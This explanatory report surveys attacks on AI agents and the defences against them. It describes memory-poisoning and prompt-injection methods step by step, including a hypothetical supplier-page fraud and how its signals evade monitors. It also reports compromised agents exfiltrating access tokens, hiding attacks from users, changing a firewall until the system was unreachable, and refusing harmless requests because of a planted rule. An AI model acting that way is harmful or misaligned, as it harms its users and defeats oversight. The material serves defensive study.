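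The note has no effect until the agent retrieves it. Many memory systems compare the meaning of a new request with the stored notes and add the closest matches to the prompt. An attacker can't see future requests but can often guess their topic and word the note to match. Other agents load their saved notes at the start of every session, so the note doesn't have to match a request.

Chu points out that planting a malicious note in an agent's memory looks like a normal write, using it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. In Chu's example, a customer sends a help-desk agent a receipt containing microscopic text that tells the agent to remember to approve a certain user's refunds above $500 without verification. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves this note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000, and both sessions look routine in the logs.

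The planted text does not need to contain a command. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide stating that users normally re-enter their passwords at a certain outside address. Of the four prompt-injection detectors they tested, the best caught 84 percent of attacks with recognisable signals, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43 percent of those that resembled ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures.

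ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the security company Forcepoint demonstrated the whole sequence on a travel assistant. Forcepoint's researchers hid text in a page that looked like an emergency booking guide. The assistant saved the hidden claim as a fact and later recommended a fake travel provider.

### MINJA and its assumptions

Early research on memory poisoning often assumed that the attacker could edit the memory store directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account. The attack relies on all users sharing one memory, so the agent may use records of one person's requests when it answers another's. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first need access to the victim's, for example by taking over their account.

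Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records, and an attacker wants it to return patient B's prescription whenever someone asks for patient A's. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a statement that A's data is now saved under B. The agent looks up B, then saves the question and its reasoning as an example for later. The attacker asks more questions about A, each time with a shorter version of the added statement. The agent keeps looking up B because it retrieves its earlier examples. Eventually the memory contains normal questions about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and copies the reasoning.

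Dong and colleagues report an average injection success of 98.2 percent, meaning that the agent produced the intended false reasoning for that share of the attacker's own queries. The agent repeated the false reasoning for an average of 76.8 percent of victims' later queries. This rate ranged from 57.0 percent for switching patients to 98.9 percent for switching products in a simulated shop. Both rates count faulty reasoning in a test, so they don't measure how often a patient would receive the wrong drug.

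The memories in these tests were also small, starting with four records or none. Most tests then mixed 15 attack queries with 50 legitimate ones. When the researchers raised the number of legitimate queries from 25 to 100, success at switching patients fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent, but it stayed above 80 percent in the two other settings they tried. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) calls the original evaluation largely idealised. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a store of 1,000 memories diluted MINJA 4.6-fold. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier attack through tool outputs, which worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times and would therefore fail against a memory system that removes duplicates.

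### Tests on recent products

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested an attack that does not need a shared memory. The attacker controls a document that the user gives to an assistant, and uses it to try to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The researchers measured separately whether six models saved the memory, retrieved it in a new conversation and acted on it. To compare the later stages fairly, they added false memories to every model's store, including those of models that had rarely saved one themselves. The table gives the results for two models when the false memory concerned an action, such as where to upload files, and the later request was on a related topic.

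| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| The memory system retrieves it | 96% | 94% |
| The agent acts on it once retrieved | 79% | 60% |

Claude was much better at refusing to save the false memory, but usually acted on one that was already there. When the researchers combined the stages, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of these cases, depending on the model. It succeeded at most 5 percent of the time when the later request was on an unrelated topic. The memory system retrieved the false memory much less often for such requests, and the agents seldom acted on it even when the system did retrieve it.

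Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, saved it in 22. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures are not general success rates, but they show that the laboratory results carried over to real products in spring 2026. All three tests used models that may be more vulnerable than their successors.

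### How a poisoned memory spreads

Yang and colleagues tracked poisoned notes over longer periods of work. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with up to 60 sessions. In the main tests, they added malicious text to one tool result in the first task, then let the agent carry on normally. They used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

Four of the systems stored the text in some form almost every time, but one of them, Graphiti, retrieved it in only 33 percent of later tasks, compared with 90 percent for A-MEM. In one run, Graphiti saved the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left out the malicious part. In sequences that stayed within one type of work, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15 to 46 percent of cases. This rose to between 30 and 71 percent when the researchers tailored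 the text to each memory system.

When an agent acts on a poisoned note, it may also save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the same false information. This happened in all five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes make a malicious instruction look like an established practice. The copies also make the instruction harder to remove, because they remain after the original is deleted.

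The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 conversations, just as MINJA was weaker with a larger store. In the Letta system, it no longer affected any later tasks. In Memora, it affected only 5 percent of later tasks, but 45 percent of the sequences contained at least one affected task.

### Four time classes

Chu classifies attacks by the time between planting something and the harm it causes.

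| Time class | When the harm occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | In the same model call | An injected command makes the assistant reveal its budget |
| Within a session | Later in the same session | A false claim early in a conversation changes a later plan |
| Across sessions | In a later session | A poisoned note changes a payment weeks afterwards |
| Not bounded by sessions | At any time, or gradually | A trigger trained into the model activates after months of normal use |

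The last class also includes drift, in which an agent's behaviour slowly changes because it keeps learning from biased sources. Drift doesn't require anyone to plant malicious text, so there is none to find.

To see which attacks researchers had studied, Chu sorted 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 by time class and by which of seven layers of an agent system they concerned. Some papers fit more than one category, so there were 144 assignments in total. Of these, 63 were for immediate attacks, 42 for attacks within a session, 21 for attacks across sessions and 18 for attacks not bounded by sessions.

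The least studied region combines the two slower classes with the three layers that cover coordination between agents, the supply chain and governance. It has nine assignments (6.3 percent), while an even spread would put about 31 there. Poisoning an agent's memory across sessions falls outside this region, in a group with six papers.

No second person checked Chu's coding, and Chu warns that any individual count could be off by one. The search also largely excluded conference talks by hackers and reports from security companies. The overall gap is probably real, since the figure stayed below 9 percent when Chu varied the coding. Chu's claim that the region contains the most severe threats is a judgement that counting papers can't support.

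Chu's claim that no benchmark in the survey covers either of the slower classes was too strong even when it was made. The survey describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for triggers hidden in models, and *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a test of memory poisoning in February. In that test, hidden text in emails, code comments and product descriptions plants false user preferences in the agent's memory, and these later lead the agent to do something it would normally refuse. Dash and colleagues added another benchmark in June, and MemoryDojo followed in November. None of these benchmarks measures slow drift over hundreds of sessions.

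### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some agents change their tools or code as well as their notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies itself to perform better, keeps the changes across sessions, and decides on them without approval at each step. For example, Reflexion saves written criticism of its own mistakes, Voyager writes its own tools, and Gödel Agent rewrites its own code.

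When an agent saves procedures it learns from its tasks, one malicious document can have a lasting effect. If the agent reads the document during a task, the procedure it saves, perhaps as a program, may include a malicious step. Dash and colleagues add that an agent may treat every run without an error as evidence that the procedure works. Later improvements then build on the malicious step instead of removing it. An agent that can edit its own code may also remove the checks meant to constrain it.

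Lin and colleagues compared two popular open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a background process reviews the agent's work and writes new skills as program files. OpenClaw puts proposed skills in a queue until the user approves them. The researchers ran 40 attack scenarios three times each, with GPT-5 as the model. Ten scenarios targeted integrity, ten confidentiality, ten availability and ten privacy.

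All 40 attacks persisted in Hermes when they went through the background process, which by default does not use the security scanner. The researchers also sent them through the separate route for installing skills, where the scanner does run, and it blocked only one. In one scenario, Hermes retrieved a document that led it to write a skill that seemed to check access tokens but also sent them to an outside address.

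OpenClaw held all 40 attacks in its queue, which Lin and colleagues count as a complete success for the defense. But the queue protects users only if they reject the malicious proposals, and approval fatigue could lead them to accept some. The test measured whether malicious content persisted, not what damage it caused.

Dash and colleagues compared the same two assistants and found that OpenClaw was vulnerable too. They used a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and mostly tested ordinary memory notes instead of new skills. OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34 percent of attempts and Hermes in 67 percent. Of the saved notes, 17 percent affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65 percent in Hermes. The attack succeeded at both stages in about 5 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 43 percent on Hermes. Hermes did worse partly because it loads its saved memory into every new session, while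 OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent requests it.

### From a supplier's page to a payment

An attack can cross several interfaces through the purchasing assistant's notes, even though the assistant doesn't rewrite its own code. Suppose an attacker breaks into the website of the furniture maker's main supplier and adds hidden text to the delivery page. The text gives the attacker's account number as the supplier's account at a new bank, and contains no instructions.

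An employee asks the assistant to check delivery times for glue. The assistant reads the page, answers correctly and saves a note with the delivery times and the "new" bank details. Five weeks later, another employee asks it to pay the supplier's invoice for $1,840. The invoice shows the old account, but the assistant retrieves the note, concludes that the invoice template is out of date and pays the attacker. It then tells the supplier's sales agent that it has paid into the new account and asks the agent to release the order.

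| When | Boundary crossed | What a monitor there would record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Environment to agent: the assistant reads the page | A page from an approved supplier, with hidden text but no command |
| Day 1 | Agent to memory: it saves the note | A routine note about a supplier |
| Week 5 | User to agent: an employee requests the payment | A genuine request from an authorised employee |
| Week 5 | Memory to agent: it retrieves the note | A relevant note for a payment to this supplier |
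| Week 5 | Agent to environment: it calls the payment tool | A payment below $2,000, to a familiar name but a new account |
| Week 5 | Agent to another agent: it messages the sales agent | A correctly signed message from a regular customer |
| Week 5 | Agent to user: it reports back | The right supplier, invoice and amount |

This chain is hypothetical, but its parts resemble attacks that researchers have carried out. Forcepoint's travel assistant retained a false fact from hidden text, and Choi and colleagues showed that false data can redirect an agent even when the data contains no instructions.

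The attack is easiest to detect on the page and at the payment tool. A monitor that compared the page's source with what a browser displays would find the hidden text, but some web designers hide text for harmless reasons. A monitor with a list of past payments would flag the new account, but suppliers sometimes change banks. Each signal is weak alone, and they appear five weeks apart. By the time of the payment, the attacker may have restored the page, so the firm could connect the two signals only if the assistant had saved the source of the bank details with the note.

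The message to the sales agent could expose the fraud, because the supplier has its own correct bank details. If the agent checks the account number against these, it can report the mistake within seconds. But if the supplier's agent saves the number as the supplier's new account, it could give the attacker's bank details to other customers.

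## How well agents resist and which defences suit each interface

Many of the success rates in earlier sections come from older models or from small systems built for experiments. The best evidence on leading commercial models comes from a public hacking contest and from test results that developers publish when they release a model. Both mostly measure indirect prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about poisoned memories or dishonest agents.

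### A public contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

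Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with an agent already working for a user. The participant wrote the text for one marked spot, such as the body of an email, and the agent then took a single turn. In one scenario, the agent was looking for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Most scenarios also required the agent's reply to conceal the attack, so the attack did not succeed if the agent did the harm but told the user about it.

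Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so an expert's success rate could be well above the average. A model with a low rate can also still fail in many scenarios. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

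The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One template, which described the agent as being inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it against another's.

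How well a model resisted attacks seemed to depend more on how the company trained it than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) compares models using threat snapshots, which freeze an agent at the moment an attack arrives. A snapshot specifies the agent's prompt and tools, where the attacker's text enters, and what counts as a success. Testers can give the same snapshot to many models without building a working agent around each one. Bazinska and colleagues made ten snapshots and drew on about 194,000 attacks by players of an online game. They found that models resisted better when they reasoned before answering, and that larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Snapshots don't test whether an agent would have retrieved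 the attacker's text, or whether a note it saved would cause harm weeks later.

### Results for newer models

Developers report tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives separate results for different kinds of work. The table shows how the model did when it reasoned before acting.

| Setting | Attacks and attempts | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
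|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 28 scenarios | 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, an automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, in 4 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
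| Browser, 129 scenarios | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios | No successes |

Shade is a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which check each tool result for signs of injection before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

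On the mixed tasks, Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another company. Attackers beat it 16.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes a larger version of the same benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 failed within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent, probably because the added scenarios and attacks were harder for it. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, failed 9.2 percent of the time, and most of the others failed between 24 and 53 percent of the time. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved computer use, where the agent works through a graphical screen.

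Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model that resists injection better is therefore not guaranteed to resist malicious users better.

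Smaller models have improved too. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models in resisting attackers that adapt to their target. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was still weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, again mostly in computer use.

Anthropic has published more detail than its competitors. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 did not give success rates for different kinds of work or show how the rates change with repeated attempts.

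### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 87 percent after 200. We can use published results to check whether attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and the July card gives figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Superalign summarises, gives figures for computer use without safeguards.

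| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances every time, and the gap is largest for long series of attempts. For Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have given the attacker a 79 percent chance of success, but the attacker needed 200 to reach that level.

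The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. An average of 17.8 percent can combine scenarios where almost every attempt works with others where none does. Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for computer use, and 78.6 percent matches 11 out of 14. If the February test used the same number, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed in the other three. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent, or 8 out of 14.

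The July results for Opus 5 show this more clearly. All of its computer-use failures came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attacks succeeded. If every scenario had carried the average risk of 0.54 percent per attack, the attacker should have broken about nine of them.

A published average is therefore a poor guide to the furniture maker's own risk. Its purchasing assistant might resemble the one scenario where an attempt succeeded, or any of those where every attempt failed. The firm can find out only by testing its own set-up.

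An attacker can also send one email to many companies instead of many emails to one. If the success rate is 0.2 percent, an email that reaches 1,000 similar agents will hijack two of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### What happens when the attacker improves

A fixed set of attacks becomes a less informative test as developers learn to block it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The researchers used automated search and human testers to design new attacks for each defence, and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks that predated them.

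The September card for Fable 5.1 has a similar result for current models. Gray Swan made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the old version. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model, reasoning before it acts | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
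| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by the weaker attacker but almost none by the stronger one in the same scenarios. Even with probes, the stronger attacker eventually succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

Anthropic describes this as a stress test that favours the attacker much more than real conditions do. Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93 percent as a forecast. But the earlier Shade had the same advantages, so its low success rate was partly due to its own limitations as an attacker.

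The results also show that a safeguard against malicious users made the system easier for outsiders to hijack. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, this happened to about 64 percent of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks to the older model.

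Reasoning before acting usually helped agents resist attacks. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30 to 19.47 percent, but Opus 5 did slightly better without it.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. For *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples in which a user or a tool contradicted the system prompt, so that it learned to follow the higher-ranking source. Such training is the main protection against direct prompt injection, because users are supposed to give instructions, so the harness can't block those instructions outright.

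Training adds little to the cost of running the agent, but it relies on the model being able to tell where text came from. Ye and colleagues' experiments with relabelled conversations suggest that models judge this largely from the wording. Training can also make an agent reject legitimate instructions. For example, an agent that ignores every instruction in a file can't follow the ordering steps an employee has attached for it.

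Specialised training isn't necessarily enough either. In Gray Swan's contest, attackers succeeded more often against Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model trained specifically to resist injection, than against the Claude and GPT models.

Filters check text before the model reads it or actions before the agent takes them. They suit web pages, emails and tool results, which an operator can inspect first. Input filters rely on attacks looking different from ordinary content, but EchoLeak's email and Choi and colleagues' false data looked ordinary. Filters also take time and money to run and sometimes block legitimate work.

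Anthropic argues that auto mode is strong because an attack must get past the input probes and the action classifier independently. If the probes missed 20 percent of attacks and the classifier missed 10 percent, only 2 percent would get past both. But that calculation, like the formula for repeated attempts, is weak because it assumes independence. The attacks that get past one layer may be the ones most likely to get past the other. For example, an email with a plausible false account number contains no suspicious command, and the payment it causes looks like an ordinary payment.

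Probes also helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the attack success rate by 80 percent on Opus 5 but by only 19 percent on Sonnet 5.

### Separating control from untrusted data

Another approach is to assume that outside text can fool a model and to limit what a fooled model can change. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, CaMeL. CaMeL uses two models and a program that checks what each piece of data may be used for.

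Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to pay today's invoice from the glue supplier. The first model sees only her request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in those two values. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before making the payment, it applies a rule written in advance, for example that account numbers must come from the list of approved suppliers. If the number came from the email, the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

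A sentence in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The sentence could still change the account number, so the system also needs the rule. This protection holds even if the attacker completely controls the second model's output, so it doesn't depend on how well either model recognises attacks.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the employee will get a stream of approval requests. These drawbacks can be greater in other set-ups, as they were for the strict data tracking that Choi and colleagues tested.

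CaMeL works best when the request alone determines the steps. If the employee writes "deal with this email", the right steps depend on the email's contents, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. CaMeL also doesn't stop an email from distorting a summary. If the employee only wants to know what the supplier wrote, a false answer can mislead her without any forbidden tool call.

### Limiting combinations of permissions

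Operators can also prevent some attacks by never giving one agent every ability the attack needs. In June 2025, the developer Simon Willison called one dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three, so removing any one of them would have stopped it.

The test is easy to apply, but many useful tools fail it. The purchasing assistant's mailbox alone has all three properties, because it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send replies. The trifecta also covers only data theft, so it misses other attacks, such as an injected instruction to pay a false invoice.

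Meta published a broader version in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. The furniture maker could follow the rule by splitting the work. One session would read invoices and fill in a form, with no access to payments. After an employee checked the form, a new session would make the payment without seeing the email.

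The rule assumes that a new session starts clean, but lasting memory can carry false data into it, as in the five-week fraud against the furniture maker. An agent can also do damage with only two of the properties. If an agent reads public comments and edits a public website, an attacker could use it to post a fraudulent offer even if it has no access to secrets. Approval fatigue can also weaken human supervision where the rule requires it.

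### Identity, tools and memory

The defences above mainly deal with untrusted text. Weaknesses at particular interfaces need checks in the harness or in the systems around it.

| Interface | Defence | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The harness limits data access and spending for each account | The person using the account is its owner | Unusual but legitimate orders need an exception |
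| Other agents | Signed Agent Cards, and credentials that work for one task only | The genuine agent is honest and nobody has hijacked it | Companies must issue, check and withdraw keys |
| Tools | Someone reviews the full description, keeps that version, and restricts the tool's access to files and the network | The reviewed version was safe | Updates arrive later, including security fixes |
| Memory | The harness stores the source of each note and checks it before a sensitive action | The source survives when the agent summarises or copies the note | More checks, and fewer notes the agent can use freely |

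Only the memory check would have directly stopped the five-week fraud, because the employee, the payment tool and the message to the supplier's agent were all genuine.

Memory checks are hard to build because one note can combine several sources. If the assistant writes one note about both the supplier's page and an old invoice, the harness has to label the whole note with the less trusted source. Over time, most of the memory could end up with that label, and the firm would then have to either approve many routine actions by hand or relax the check. The firm can avoid some of this by keeping bank details in a separate list that the assistant can read but not change.

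### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and OpenAI made a similar admission. Seven months later, however, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios, but that this held only with auto mode on.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios do not rule out vulnerabilities. If 2.3 percent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for whatever works and repeat it, rather than choosing at random.

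Attack success rates also depend on who wrote the attacks. For the September version of the browser test, Anthropic generated attacks by testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on newer ones. They still worked on Fable 5.1 without safeguards in 2.64 percent of attempts, so they weren't obsolete, but this method doesn't include a search for ways around auto mode itself. In the coding tests, a better attacker raised the success rate on Opus 5 from under 3 percent to over 90 percent. A comparable effort against auto mode might fail, but the published results don't show whether it would.

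These tests also measure only whether a model follows a planted instruction. A model could ignore every such instruction and still pay the wrong account because an email contained false data.

The two views are partly about different things. David C's claim is about guarantees like those parameterised queries give a database, and a low attack success rate is not a guarantee, however low it is. The recent results are about how often attacks work. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8, compared with 3.70 percent against Opus 5. This improvement probably helps a lot against the crude attacks found so far on the open web. It helps less against a group that can spend months on one target, as the Binance hackers did.

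CaMeL shows that ordinary software around a model can provide guarantees about some actions, even if the model remains easy to confuse. The furniture maker could make it impossible for the assistant to pay an account that isn't on its finance department's list. It could not be as certain about the assistant's advice on which glue to buy, because that advice depends on how a model interprets what strangers have written.

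## Threat taxonomies built on a lifecycle

The furniture maker needs an orderly account of what can go wrong before it can choose among these defences. Lifecycle taxonomies sort threats by the stage at which they arise in building, running or interacting with an agent. They are popular in research on agent security, but researchers use "lifecycle" for at least four different sequences.

| What the lifecycle follows | Stages | What separates the stages |
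|---|---|---|
| An agent's exchanges | User and agent, agent and agent, agent and environment | Who or what the agent communicates with |
| One agent's operating cycle | Initialization, input, inference, decision, execution | The step the agent has reached in its work |
| A model's development and use | From data collection through training and release to retirement | The state of the model, or a change in attackers, exposed artifacts or access |
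| An agent's changes to itself | Bootstrap, propose, evaluate, commit, serve | What has happened to a proposed change |

An attack can fit clearly into one lifecycle and have no place in another, so a firm that adopts a lifecycle taxonomy has to check which lifecycle it describes.

### Exchanges with users, agents and the environment

Kong and colleagues call their three classes of communication "stages" and present them as covering the whole lifecycle of agent communication. Yet their example of a trip to Beijing moves back and forth between the classes. After a weather check, several agents each receive part of the job, and one of them searches a database of tourist spots before returning its results. The classes therefore occur in the order user, environment, agents, environment, agents, user.

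A simpler task might involve no other agents. Only the start is fixed, because Kong and colleagues define agent communication as always tracing back to a user's task. Their scheme therefore sorts threats by counterpart (user, other agent or environment) rather than by time. Calling the classes "stages" is misleading because it suggests that an agent finishes with one counterpart before it moves to the next. In practice, an assistant that has read a poisoned web page goes straight back to its user with whatever it picked up there.

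Sorting attacks by the agent's counterpart works well when the counterpart is the attacker. A fake sales agent that misleads the purchasing assistant, for example, clearly belongs under communication between agents. The scheme works less well when the attacker is someone else. Kong and colleagues list indirect prompt injection among the attacks by malicious users, although a third party plants the text and the user may be honest. The same list includes models poisoned during training so that a particular phrase makes them produce endless output. A user triggers the damage, but the scheme doesn't cover training, when the poisoning took place.

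The definition also leaves out some exchanges that matter to security. A call from one tool to another does not count as agent communication, because neither tool is an agent. The definition would cover a corrupted library inside the payment tool only when the tool returned a false result to the assistant.

When the agent itself is the attacker, it matters less whether its target is a user, another agent or the environment. Kong and colleagues discuss defences against compromised agents together because the same measures protect all three.

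### The operating cycle of one agent

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a single agent's work into five stages. During initialization, the agent loads its system prompt, settings and plugins. It then takes in requests and outside data (input), reasons about them using its memory (inference), chooses a tool and its parameters (decision), and acts (execution). The researchers demonstrated a problem at each stage on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant.

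A month later, several of the same researchers published a follow-up, *AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which renamed the third stage "memory" and linked each stage to a trust boundary. The table combines these boundaries with the cases from the first paper.

| Stage | Trust boundary | What happened on OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Between the agent and its suppliers | A malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate one and gave the attacker's output in reply to an ordinary request |
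| Input | Between instructions and data | The agent read a web page and produced the attacker's text instead of doing its task |
| Inference, later memory | Between temporary and lasting state | The agent refused harmless requests in later sessions because of a false rule in its memory |
| Decision | Between the user's intent and the agent's plan | Asked for a basic security check, the agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system |
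| Execution | Between the agent and its environment | Steps that looked harmless separately formed a chain of scripts that used up the machine's resources |

The decision case is unusual because it had no attacker. Each tool call seemed reasonable given the one before, and the user had asked for nothing harmful. The case would be hard to place in a scheme that sorts threats by counterpart, but it has an obvious place in the operating cycle. Deng and colleagues' cases show only that each threat is possible, though the paper presents them as evidence of how prevalent the threats are.

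The stages follow the order of the agent's work, but some boundaries are hard to find in a running system. A model may reason about a request and choose a tool in a single stretch of output, so the harness can't always detect where inference ends and decision begins. The new name partly solves this, since software can observe a write to memory. It also moves reasoning into the decision stage.

Initialization can also continue after work begins. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, and an agent may install a new skill halfway through a job. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by having their first layer of defence check skills whenever someone adds or changes them.

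Deng and colleagues match 15 threats to five layers of defence, one for each stage. This helps agent designers see where each check belongs. They argue that a defence at a single point is inadequate, but their own table matches ten of the 15 threats to only one layer. Prompt injection, for example, is matched only to the input layer, and memory poisoning only to the layer that protects the agent's internal state.

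The table probably understates the protection. If an injected instruction to send out a file gets past the input checks, controls at the execution stage could still block the transfer. The table counts that as a defence against data exfiltration, a separate threat, so one attack appears as two threats with one defence each. The ticks are also based on what each layer is designed to do, not on tests of whether it works.

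Deng and colleagues start their lifecycle with a finished model and assume its weights are trustworthy, so poisoned training data is outside their scope.

### From training data to retirement

The third kind of lifecycle covers how that model came to exist. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 900 papers and divides a model's life into data preparation, pre-training, post-training, deployment and commercial use. Pre-training is the first, very large round of learning from text. Post-training includes fine-tuning the model for particular uses and aligning it with human preferences. The boundaries depend mostly on whether the model's parameters are changing, as they do during training, or fixed, as they are by deployment.

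This scheme covers causes that precede an agent's first task. The survey cites a line of research in which poisoning as little as 0.1 percent of the pre-training data had effects that persisted after extensive fine-tuning. The furniture maker could inspect every email and tool description its assistant reads without finding such a cause. But the scheme is coarse for anyone who operates an agent, because it groups attacks through tools, memory and the environment under deployment.

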